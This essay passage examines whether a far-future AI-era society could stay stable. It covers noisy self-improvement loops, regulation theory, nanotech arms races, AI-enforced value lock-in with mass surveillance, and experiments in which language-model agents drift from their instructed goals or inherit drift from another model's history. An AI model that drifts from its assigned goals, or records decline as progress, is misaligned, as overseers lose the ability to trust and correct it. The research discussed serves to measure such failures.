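Systems that improve themselves can also get stuck. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use a language model to write programs, select the best ones, and show them to the model as examples for its next attempt. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) reports tests in which this process stalled and did worse than asking the model afresh. It suggests that when a problem needs specialised knowledge, the earlier winners steer the model towards similar programs, and it proposes retraining the model during the search. The tests used one small model, so the failure may be less common in stronger systems.

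Such a system can also record decline as progress. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a system that proposes several changes to itself, scores them on a limited set of questions, and adopts the top scorer if it seems to beat the current version. Suppose every proposed change makes the system 0.1 points worse, but in half the rounds one of them looks like an improvement by chance. After 100 rounds the system will have recorded about 50 improvements and become about 5 points worse. Proposing more changes per round increases the risk, because one of them is more likely to score well by chance, while testing on more questions reduces it.

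This calculation assumes fresh questions every round and proposals of equal quality, so it describes a worse case than usual. But it also applies beyond software. A society that judged its novelties by a quick and noisy test could keep changing and believe it was improving while it got steadily worse.

### What seems to keep novelty going

Novelty needs some variation, but more isn't always better. In Echo with no mutation, a single genotype takes over. With mutation near its maximum, almost every child differs from its parent, so good genes can't spread. Of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues compared, the three fittest were those whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold. But the least fit population, which was also the slowest to improve, had an unusual number of a more disruptive kind of mutation. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that these mutations led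 it into a dead end.

Digital minds can copy themselves without errors, so a digital society might not produce variation automatically. Someone would have to keep choosing to create different minds. Bacteria vary because they can't avoid copying errors, so they are a poor guide to whether variation would continue in a digital society.

Fecundity seems to depend most on earlier novelties altering the environment. Lenski's bacteria show that small improvements can continue for tens of thousands of generations without much change in the surroundings. In Geb, by contrast, each successful species becomes part of the environment that the next one must adapt to. Channon quotes Stout and Spector, who tried to trick the activity test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. They concluded that lasting innovation requires goals that always change but keep old adaptations useful. This is hard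 to achieve because the goals must change enough to require new inventions, but not so much that those inventions can't build on earlier ones.

Human technology has often met both demands. Cars, for example, created a need for petrol stations without making the wheel useless. A superhuman society would meet them for as long as its inventions kept creating new problems worth solving. We can't use a simulation to find out how long that would be, because its designer decides in advance what its creatures can sense and do.

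To keep producing novelty, a system must also be able to survive local failures, which is easier when its populations are partly separate. In Channon's second set of twenty Geb runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated when their only remaining species stopped reproducing. He blames the tiny populations and expects the problem to disappear in larger ones. When an earlier run stagnated in a similar way, he found that adding a few creatures from any other run was enough to restart it. The newcomers quickly replaced the stagnant species.

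If one population in four fails, and failures are independent, the chance that five separate populations all fail is about one in a thousand. That chance is much higher if the populations share a flaw, as copies of the same mind would. A society under a singleton could count as one population or as many, depending on whether the singleton lets its regions develop differently.

Failure doesn't have to be permanent either. Lenski's laboratory can restart a lost population from frozen samples, and a digital society could restart a culture that had reached a dead end from a saved copy. But if every part of the society had stagnated, there might be nobody left who saw a reason to do so.

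## Would disturbances be damped or amplified?

Accidents, quarrels and inventions would continue to disturb a post-scarcity society even if its culture had stagnated. The society would stay close to its existing state if its institutions damped each disturbance, but if they amplified even a few, a small event could push it into a different state or destroy it.

### How a correction can make things worse

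A thermostat works by negative feedback, heating a room that is too cold and cooling one that is too hot. But the correction also has to be the right size. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too hot, and suppose that every minute the thermostat removes a fraction c of the error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − c·x(t)

This is the earlier drift model without the noise, with a = 1 − c. A small c brings the error smoothly towards zero, and c = 2 gives the endless cycle of 10 and −10. If the room starts 10 degrees too hot and c is 1.5, the thermostat overshoots and the error goes to −5, then 2.5, but it still shrinks towards zero. If c is 2.5, the error goes to −15, then 22.5, and keeps growing, even though every correction is in the right direction.

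Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the thermostat acts on a reading that is one minute old, so that x(t+1) = x(t) − c·x(t−1). With c = 1, which would fix the error at once without the delay, the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and then repeats. Any larger c makes the swings grow. If the reading is ten minutes old, the thermostat can correct only about 15% of the error each minute before the swings start to grow. A regulator with a long delay therefore has to make small corrections, so a fast disturbance can do damage before it is corrected.

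This could be a serious problem for a government of humans. If its citizens were digital minds running a million times faster than its officials, they would experience the month it took to pass a law as about 83,000 years.

### Ashby's law

A regulator also needs enough different responses. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He judged a regulator by how much information it blocks. If an air conditioner works perfectly and the blinds are drawn, people in the room can't tell what the weather is like outside.

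Ashby describes regulation as a game. One player, D, chooses a disturbance. The other player, R, sees the choice and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. Suppose that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. If D has nine disturbances and R has three responses, R can't get the number of possible outcomes below three, however well it plays. Measured in bits, the rule is

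V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V, the variety, is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It is a theorem about tables, so no new device can get around it.

A regulator still doesn't have to respond actively to every disturbance. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it from bites and blows without the tortoise having to tell them apart. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this passive protection by subtracting a further term, K, from the right-hand side of its inequality.

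In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His information comes through ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need to follow every enemy move.

Ashby also applied the law to dictators. By this measure, he wrote, Hitler's control over Germany, though often called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future. The figure seems too low for what Hitler's regime could do, because a dictator has officials, and fear makes many citizens regulate themselves.

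A future dictator could have billions of AI deputies, and so would no longer be limited by one person's attention. But the citizens would have AI systems too, and if AI multiplied both sides' capacities by the same factor, any existing gap between them would widen. Suppose society can produce 100 bits of disturbance and its government can produce 80 bits of response. At least 2²⁰ outcomes, or about a million, then remain possible. If AI doubles both figures, the gap grows to 40 bits and at least a trillion outcomes remain possible. If the government had started with 120 bits, its surplus would have doubled from 20 bits to 40.

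Many of the remaining outcomes may not matter, since a regulator only has to keep them within an acceptable range. The government could also reduce the disturbances it faces by keeping most of the computing power for itself, forbidding dangerous equipment, or filling society with copies of one mind, which would tend to react alike. Superhuman AI therefore helps a regulator most where power is already unequal, and it helps only if the AI deputies stay loyal.

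Even perfect regulation doesn't make everything stand still. In Ashby's example, a driver on a winding lane keeps the car at a nearly constant distance from the verge only by continually moving the steering wheel. Likewise, a government might have to keep changing its laws and policing methods to hold power for a million years.

### May's limit on size

Even if every part of a society corrects its own errors, the connections between the parts can make the whole unstable. Ashby and Mark Gardner used a computer to study randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. As they added connections, the systems tended to stay stable up to a critical point and then suddenly became unstable. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), the ecologist Robert May confirmed this mathematically for large systems and calculated the critical point.

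Jacquet and colleagues (2016) give his criterion for stability as

σ√(SC) < d

Here S is the number of parts (species, in an ecosystem), C is the probability that any two of them interact, σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths, and d is how strongly each part restrains itself. In units where d is 1, the left-hand side must be below 1.

If σ is 0.2 and C is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.63 for a system with 100 parts, which is stable, and 2 for one with 1,000 parts, which is unstable. The limit for stability is 250 parts. The square root appears because the influences on each part have random directions and partly cancel. In the smaller system, about ten others affect each part, but their combined influence is only about √10 times as strong as that of a single one.

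May's criterion covers small disturbances near an equilibrium. A system that fails it will move away from that equilibrium but may settle into another arrangement instead of collapsing. Sinha and Sinha (2005), in *Evidence of universality for the May-Wigner stability theorem for random networks*, tested networks whose parts had complicated behaviour of their own. They measured how many parts stayed active in the long run, and the results closely matched May's criterion.

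May's result assumes random connections, but nobody would design a society that way. Ecosystems aren't random either, and highly complex ones such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extended May's result to particular kinds of relationship, including that between predators and prey, where more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey. Pairs like this make a system more stable. By the paper's formula, if interaction strengths follow a normal distribution, the limit in the example rises from 250 parts to about 1,900. An auditor and a company tempted to cheat might form such a pair, because more fraud brings more audits, which reduce fraud.

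But structure can also reduce stability. Allesina and Tang found that competition and mutual benefit are both destabilizing, and that giving predator–prey networks the structure of real food webs makes them less likely to be stable. So the objection shows that a large society can be stable, but its designers would have to choose the right structure.

One option is to divide the society. If 1,000 parts form ten separate blocks of 100, with the same connections as before inside each block and none between them, each block scores 0.63 and is stable. But the blocks would be hard to keep apart when people in different blocks want to trade and talk. If every part in the example interacted with every other part, the limit would fall to 25 parts. Superhuman planners could simulate a proposed connection before allowing it, but that would help only if they had the authority to refuse it.

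### Richardson's arms race

Molecular manufacturing would severely test any such authority, because its machines could copy themselves. Ashby points out that if a thing's presence in one part of a large system makes it more likely to appear in another, the system is unstable while that thing is absent. The lifeless Earth was almost in equilibrium, but a single self-reproducing molecule was enough to end that state. A world without self-copying weapons might be similarly unstable.

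Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that academics give little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing. The military arguments about it therefore rest on reasoning and analogy rather than tests of real systems.

The standard model of an arms race is much older than these arguments. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, represented the arms of two countries by x and y:

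dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure restraint, which comes mainly from the cost of keeping weapons. The grievances, g and h, would lead each country to arm even if the other had no weapons. The race settles if ab is greater than kl.

Suppose both countries have a restraint of 0.2 a year and a grievance of 1. If the reaction is 0.1, then ab is 0.04 and kl is 0.01, so the race settles with 10 units of arms on each side. If the reaction is 0.4, kl is 0.16 and arms eventually grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, which doubles them about every three and a half years. Any difference between the two arsenals shrinks even as both keep growing.

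Positive feedback can also speed up disarmament. If the reaction stays at 0.4 but both countries have goodwill instead of a grievance, so that g and h are −1, there is a tipping point at 5 units. If each country starts with 4, they disarm completely in about eight years, but if each starts with 6, their arsenals double in just under ten.

Abundance would probably make the model less stable. Cost restrains each side less when weapons are cheap, and each side is likely to react more strongly to the other's weapons if falling behind for even a few hours is dangerous. However, the model leaves out limited resources and cannot represent a surprise attack.

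### Gubrud on striking first

Both matter to Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper he wrote in the 1990s while at the University of Maryland. He suggests that self-copying machines might need as little as 15 minutes to reproduce, so every generation a country loses would leave it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. The gap widens quickly if both sides keep doubling:

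| Head start | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 |
| 2.5 hours | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 5 hours | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

Such growth can't last long. A kilogram of these machines would become a billion tonnes after 40 doublings, or ten hours. If materials ran out at that point, a country with a one-hour head start would be 16 times stronger for most of the day and would then lose its advantage within an hour. Gubrud worries about this situation because a government that knows its lead is temporary may feel compelled to use it.

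He doesn't expect either side to be safe even after both have run out of materials. They would keep rearranging and improving their forces, which would mingle in the oceans and in orbit. If the number of devices in a given volume of sea grew a thousandfold, the nearest enemies would be about ten times closer and would need less time to strike. A victim could program its machines to hit back automatically, but the warning can't travel between them faster than light. An attacker that struck everywhere at once would therefore gain an advantage, which would grow as the forces drew closer together.

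Nuclear weapons might deter such an attack. But Gubrud points out that a country could also use nanotechnology to dig deep shelters for its whole population, and that these would alarm a rival because they could make a nuclear war look winnable. Countries might respond by building hundreds of thousands or millions of warheads. He is unsure whether even that threat would keep commanders calm.

The argument is strongest for rivals on or near the Earth. Gubrud accepts that distant settlements in space would be harder to surprise, and defence may be much more likely to dominate between stars. The argument also depends on speed. He expects the first systems to be slower than 15 minutes and to need special facilities, which would give governments more time to notice a build-up and negotiate.

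Gubrud proposes acting before the arms race starts. Countries would ban weapons in orbit, settle who owns resources in the oceans and space, and let each other monitor their territory. In Richardson's terms, monitoring lowers the reaction because a country no longer has to arm against weapons it only imagines. He thinks countries would eventually need a single global security system, although each could keep its own local laws.

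### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made molecular manufacturing widely known, Eric Drexler agrees with Gubrud about much of the danger. He thinks falling a single day behind could be fatal, and that a balance of power wouldn't bring stability. Two gunmen with their weapons drawn are evenly matched, but either can remove the threat by shooting first.

He proposes "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers wouldn't need to know every threat in advance, because they could build weapons and defences inside tiny sealed laboratories and test them against each other until they had a defence that reliably won.

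Drexler gives several reasons to think shields could work. Living things have defended themselves against invading replicators through a billion years of evolution, though with many failures. A defender also has prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, defenders could do a million years of design work in one year.

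*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* adds that the defenders' machines don't have to copy themselves. Factories built in advance could produce huge numbers of them before an invader had reproduced even once. If the factories could release a million at once, an invader that doubled every 15 minutes unchecked would outnumber them after five hours. If they could release a billion, it would take seven and a half hours. A thousandfold increase in production adds only two and a half hours, so the shield depends heavily on early detection.

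Delay is a problem even before the shield exists. Drexler expects dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than the defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* treats regulation mainly as a way to gain time. It assumes that someone will eventually evade the rules and build new weapons, and calls protective systems by far the greatest challenge it discusses.

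Drexler and Gubrud disagree most about who gets the technology first. Drexler expects a "leading force", presumably controlled by one government or a group of them, to gain a temporary but overwhelming advantage and probably stop its opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only weapons built in secret with limited resources. Gubrud thinks several countries will probably reach the technology at about the same time, and that no one is likely to gain such a decisive lead. If he is right, Drexler's comparison with an immune system is much less reassuring, because the attackers could have as many resources as the defenders. Drexler himself says the outcome of an open-ended arms race between such powers would be hard to predict.

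He does suggest a shield in space for evenly matched rivals. It would fire only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side launched them, and would take no daily orders from any general. Like a mountain range, it would protect both sides without threatening either. Other countries could inspect the design or help build it.

This is an improvement on a missile defence controlled by one side, which the other side might attack before it was finished. But an attack by tiny machines in a shared ocean would be harder to recognise than a mass missile launch. The shield would have to tell weapons from sensors and other harmless devices, and each side would have a reason to disguise its weapons. By Ashby's law, the shield would need different responses to threats that it couldn't treat alike.

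The two proposals might produce similar societies. Drexler's leading force could become a singleton if it never allowed a rival, and so could Gubrud's global security system if it grew strong enough to prevent any challenge. An unstable balance of power might therefore lead to a very stable arrangement in which one body holds power. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* more recently revisits Drexler's idea under the heading "Multipolar Active Shields", which suggests shields in a world with many centres of power.

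### When anyone can cause a catastrophe

Even a treaty among all governments might not prevent a catastrophe if individuals could cause one on their own. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that as people understand the world more deeply, their technology gives ordinary individuals more power both to improve it and to damage it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with a typical education could follow to do catastrophic harm.

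Nobody knows such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks that our institutions will probably lead someone to find one eventually, and that superhuman AI would speed up the discovery. Obedient AI wouldn't remove the danger, because someone could order it to cause harm. He admits his belief rests partly on intuition, and that people trained in different fields have different intuitions about how much destructive power remains undiscovered.

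Suppose a society of ten billion people has a recipe that anyone can use, and each year one person in a billion tries it. There would be about ten attempts a year. For an even chance of going a thousand years without an attempt, the annual rate would have to fall to about one person in 14 trillion. If digital minds made the population a hundred times larger, the rate would have to be a hundred times lower still.

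Nielsen also describes a model that supports the opposite conclusion. Over the past four centuries, individuals gained a great deal of power, yet violence between people declined. A common explanation is that better institutions, shared norms and greater empathy more than made up for the new dangers. If cooperation kept growing fast enough, people might do less harm even though each of them could do more. But the example above depends entirely on extremely rare people, and a general fall in violence is weak evidence about them. Nielsen doesn't think the trend will continue by itself. He wants society to speed up its work on safety along with its technology, an approach he calls "coceleration".

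Whether a discovery becomes a recipe for ruin depends partly on when it arrives. A new disease is less dangerous to a population that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if people build an effective shield first. Nielsen worries most about "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. One candidate is a self-copying machine that consumes the living world, a scenario that *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* calls "global ecophagy" and others call "grey goo". Nielsen sees precedents in the origin of life and the later rise of atmospheric oxygen caused by microbes.

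If a dominant recipe exists, the only protection may be to prevent the research that leads to it. Society would then have to deliberately freeze part of its technology. Drexler thinks that only detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop the independent development of nanotechnology indefinitely, and he doubts that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever. AI guards might stay vigilant because they wouldn't get tired or bored, but only if enforcing the ban was still their goal after a million years.

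## Could a society hold its values fixed on purpose?

A ban that has to last a million years needs guards who still want to enforce it at the end. Human institutions have never had such guards, because people die and their successors want other things. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make them possible. The paper, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, claims only that people could build an institution with such guards, not that they will. It also suggests a motive for building one. AI might speed up social change so much that anyone who wanted to stay in power even for their own lifetime would need a far more stable government than any that exists now.

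### From stored minds to loyal police

Founders who want to fix their values first have to record them. A written text leaves out most of what its writers thought, which is why nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about editing genes. A detailed digital copy of a founder's brain could answer new questions, and so could an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about how their rules apply to awkward cases.

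The institution then has to protect this record from damage. Digital data consist of separate symbols, so a computer can repair a wrong one by comparing several copies and taking the most common value. It can protect calculations similarly, running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles the hardware needed for each one.

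This works if errors occur independently, but a meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. So the institution keeps copies in distant places and replaces any it loses. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and rebuilds any lost sites at the end of each year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the risk is about one in a hundred million, unless something can destroy every site at once.

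Natural disasters could rarely stop a society from holding its values fixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate of a roughly 1 in 10,000 risk that one will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin civilisation this century. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of such a disaster would be 63%. But the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mostly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, which machines running on nuclear power wouldn't need.

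When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, briefs it and asks for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Other AI systems carry out the ruling. The institution often resets them to a tested state, and if a job requires long experience, supervisors with less exposure to it check the work.

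Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Under the argument's assumptions, it already dominates the world economically and militarily, and loyal AI systems do every essential job, so a strike or an army mutiny can't bring it down. It still has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

At the extreme, a society could assign one loyal AI system to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world then produced. If the price fell tenfold every decade, which is near the low end of the historical range, the annual cost would fall to $700 billion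 after thirty years. The three researchers doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. They are less sure about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything.

### What a majority vote can correct

A freshly started judge can still make mistakes, so the institution might ask several copies to vote. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the copies err independently. Three copies reach the wrong verdict if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

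3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. The last column of this table adds a 0.1% chance that something misleads all the copies at once. All the figures are illustrative.

| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts, independent errors only | Wrong verdicts, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If seven copies voted on one important question a year for a million years, independent errors would produce less than one wrong verdict on average. The shared flaw would produce about a thousand, and adding copies wouldn't reduce that number.

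Copies of one mind are especially likely to share flaws. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and then letting the copies discuss it. This could reveal a verdict that depends on how the case was presented, but it wouldn't reveal a prejudice that all the copies inherited from the original mind. Minds built in different ways might notice the prejudice, though the institution would then have to make sure that they all held the founders' values.

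A wrong verdict does limited harm if later judges can reverse it. Verdicts about how to alter the judges are more dangerous, because the altered judges would decide whether to undo the change.

### Millions of years and trillions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats are solid. They are less certain that people can solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended values, and that the systems will then keep those values. Alignment is still unsolved, but they expect it to be easier here than usual, because the AI systems need only be about as capable as humans, and a dominant institution could ban more capable systems that it didn't trust. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

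They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely and still last that long. Remaining stable for trillions of years is harder. Leaving aliens aside, they think such a society is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

Three things could still end it: aliens might be just as powerful, usable energy will eventually run out, and some event might disrupt the whole universe, though standard cosmology doesn't predict one. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says "forever" isn't at issue because he expects a dominant power on Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a fair correction to the word, but a billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as writing has existed.

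### Rulers who never die

MacAskill describes some simpler ways for people to keep their values in power, such as staying alive. He imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks this regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

Human goals are partly selfish, which weakens the example. Each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge, and all of them would know that he had rivals killed. AI systems designed to care about the regime and not about themselves would be safer officials for it.

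Ageing may also matter less to whether regimes survive than the example suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power in other ways first. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

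Rulers who accept death could design their successors instead. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely supported him, so he would need no secret police. Even a free society's moral views might stop changing if every generation gave its own views to the next. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances the same way, designed successors could end that progress.

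People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself permanently certain that his religion was true, and social pressure might lead more moderate people to make their own convictions unshakeable. A person would have no reason to undo some of these changes, such as one that made him want both to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting this.

Preserving values does not determine what they require in a new situation. The zealot can be certain that his scripture is true and still not know whether it allows him to delete a spare copy of himself.

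### Can a mind learn without changing its aims?

A stored mind is certain to stay the same only while nobody runs it. Once it starts work, it has to learn about the world, and what it learns may change its values. Error correction can't undo such a change, because it only makes sure that the computer carries out its program correctly, and learning is part of the program.

Engineers might be able to keep an AI system's goal separate from the rest of its mind, so that new facts change its plans but not its goal. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI system's values are spread out in the same way, an experience that changes how it thinks may also change its values.

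Even a separate goal depends on concepts whose meaning can shift. Suppose the founders tell their AI to keep every person alive, and later generations start pausing digital copies of themselves for centuries. The institution would have to decide whether a paused copy is alive, and whether deleting one of two identical copies kills a person. It could answer either way without changing the text of its constitution, but its answers would change how it treats billions of minds.

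Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest ways to notice when a mind has drifted. The institution could give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what a more-informed copy now wants, and ask it whether this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. It could also check whether the copies' verdict depends on the order in which they heard the arguments. If a question kept causing such problems, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect answer and stop thinking about it.

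These tests can't distinguish corruption from moral progress. If an eighteenth-century slave owner had stored a copy of his mind to supervise his descendants, it would have reported that the abolitionists among them had drifted from his values. The three authors acknowledge that their methods would also prevent changes that come from reflection, and they hope many people would want to allow such changes.

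Resetting can still limit drift. In the earlier drift model with no pull back (a = 1), resetting a mind every 100 steps keeps its typical distance from its original aims at 10 or less, however long the institution lasts. But a mind that needs 10,000 steps of experience to do its job well may drift ten times as far before its next reset.

A judge reset to remember only the founders' century would still need a very long briefing to rule on a case a million years later, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling. The writers would most likely be AI systems with long experience of the present, which are also the systems whose values are most likely to have drifted.

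The briefing might go wrong even if its writers were loyal. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent's stored knowledge can drift from the truth as the agent repeatedly summarises it. If each summary kept 99% of the details in the last one, only 37% would remain after a hundred summaries, and almost nothing after a thousand. The institution could avoid this by always working from the original records, but after a million years no new judge could read them all.

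There is also a moral problem if the AI systems can suffer, because constantly testing and resetting them could be a catastrophe for them. The three authors accept this, but the risk wouldn't stop an unscrupulous founder.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure drift in agents built from language models, which can pursue a task over many steps using software tools. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a fictional investment firm. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In every simulated quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks, while news articles and emails encouraged it to follow the opposite goal without ordering it to. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and compared the results with runs without this pressure.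 They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding an emphatic reminder that this was the agent's only goal significantly reduced the drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above 0 in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

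240 successes are not many for an institution that has to last a million years. An agent that fails in about 1% of runs could produce the same record, and it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next hundred runs.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message of one repeated token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they filled the history with meaningless replies in the agent's own voice, drift increased with the number of replies. They suspect that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant.

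In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model stuck to its goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. Then they let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its history to the other models, which took over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

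When the weaker model's history included a 32-step temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what the weaker model had bought.

This is a serious problem for the plan to consult fresh copies of a judge. A fresh copy also has to work from a history written by somebody else. If that history contains a predecessor's drift, every copy that reads it may be affected, and a majority vote offers little protection. The institution would need to keep drift out of the judges' sources as well as the judges themselves.

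The effect varies a lot between settings. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents ranked patients in an emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. An agent that treats the sickest patients first gets a bad score in this test, so a low drift score measures obedience and is little evidence that the goal is worth wanting.

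Keeping a model's internal settings unchanged may not be enough to prevent drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that groups of agents can drift without retraining, which suggests that the cause is the material they accumulate as they work. The evidence is still preliminary, but this explanation fits what happened in the stock-trading tests when models inherited each other's histories.

Experiments like these can't establish what a mature AI system would do over a million years. The agents got their goals from written instructions, but founders would probably train their values into the system, and neither team that ran the stock-trading simulations tested goals acquired through training. The simulations lasted tens of steps, offered two clear goals, and had no supervisors to reset an agent that went wrong. The improvement between models suggests that engineers can fix simple forms of drift.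 But researchers found inherited drift only because they tried a new test, and founders can't test their judges on situations nobody has imagined.

### Do immortal institutions rot?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to preserve an AI system's values. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI system would keep its values in a separate module that stayed fixed while everything else changed.

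Hanson explains this rot in *Will World Government Rot?* Programmers keep altering software to add features or suit new hardware, and their haphazard changes make its parts depend on each other. Each new change then takes more work, because it may break something elsewhere. Programmers can tidy the structure for a while, but they almost always end up rewriting large systems from scratch. Laws become tangled in a similar way, as Roman law did before the emperor Justinian had it simplified. Hanson worries that a world government might rot too.

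The comparison with firms and nations is easier to answer. Their members have their own aims, and people retire, quarrel and die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution whose essential workers all share its goal and never have to be replaced by strangers, so we can't predict how it would behave from the history of human organisations.

Software doesn't rot by itself either. An old program run on a perfect simulation of its original computer will behave exactly as it did on its first day. Software rots when people keep adapting it to a changing world, so Hanson's objection applies only to institutions that keep learning and adapting.

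Such an institution might keep its parts simple and separate, and replace each one before it became too tangled. It could also periodically rewrite the whole system and ask the stored judges whether the new version still served the founders. Hanson leaves open whether simplicity and modularity would be enough.

His evidence about organisations is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but a firm's chance of failing in a given year doesn't seem to depend on its age, which is surprising if firms decay over time. Premodern states fit his theory better, since a study he cites found that they became more vulnerable as they aged. A state without rivals might survive a great deal of decay, but it could also lose skills it would need in an emergency.

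Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks some forms of lock-in are likely but is sceptical of the more radical ones. No civilisation has had much central control over its culture. He expects values to keep changing wherever minds differ and some kinds of mind spread faster than others, even if every AI system starts out loyal to somebody.

One reply is that whoever controls the computers and weapons could step in when other people's values changed too much. That seems right if a single ruler controls them all and the ruler's own values are secure. It is less convincing if power is divided, because every ruler would then have to prevent the same changes, and some might benefit from allowing them.

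### The price of standing still

The surest way for an institution to keep its values from changing as it learns is to prevent learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments and prevent everyone else from investigating them. Incoherent values could then survive because nobody would discover the incoherence. If that still seemed too risky, the institution could halt technology and all social change, so that it never faced a dilemma its founders hadn't considered.

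They also allow that ambitious moral thinkers might all reach similar conclusions, wherever they started. If so, an institution could preserve very different values only by refusing to do some kinds of philosophy.

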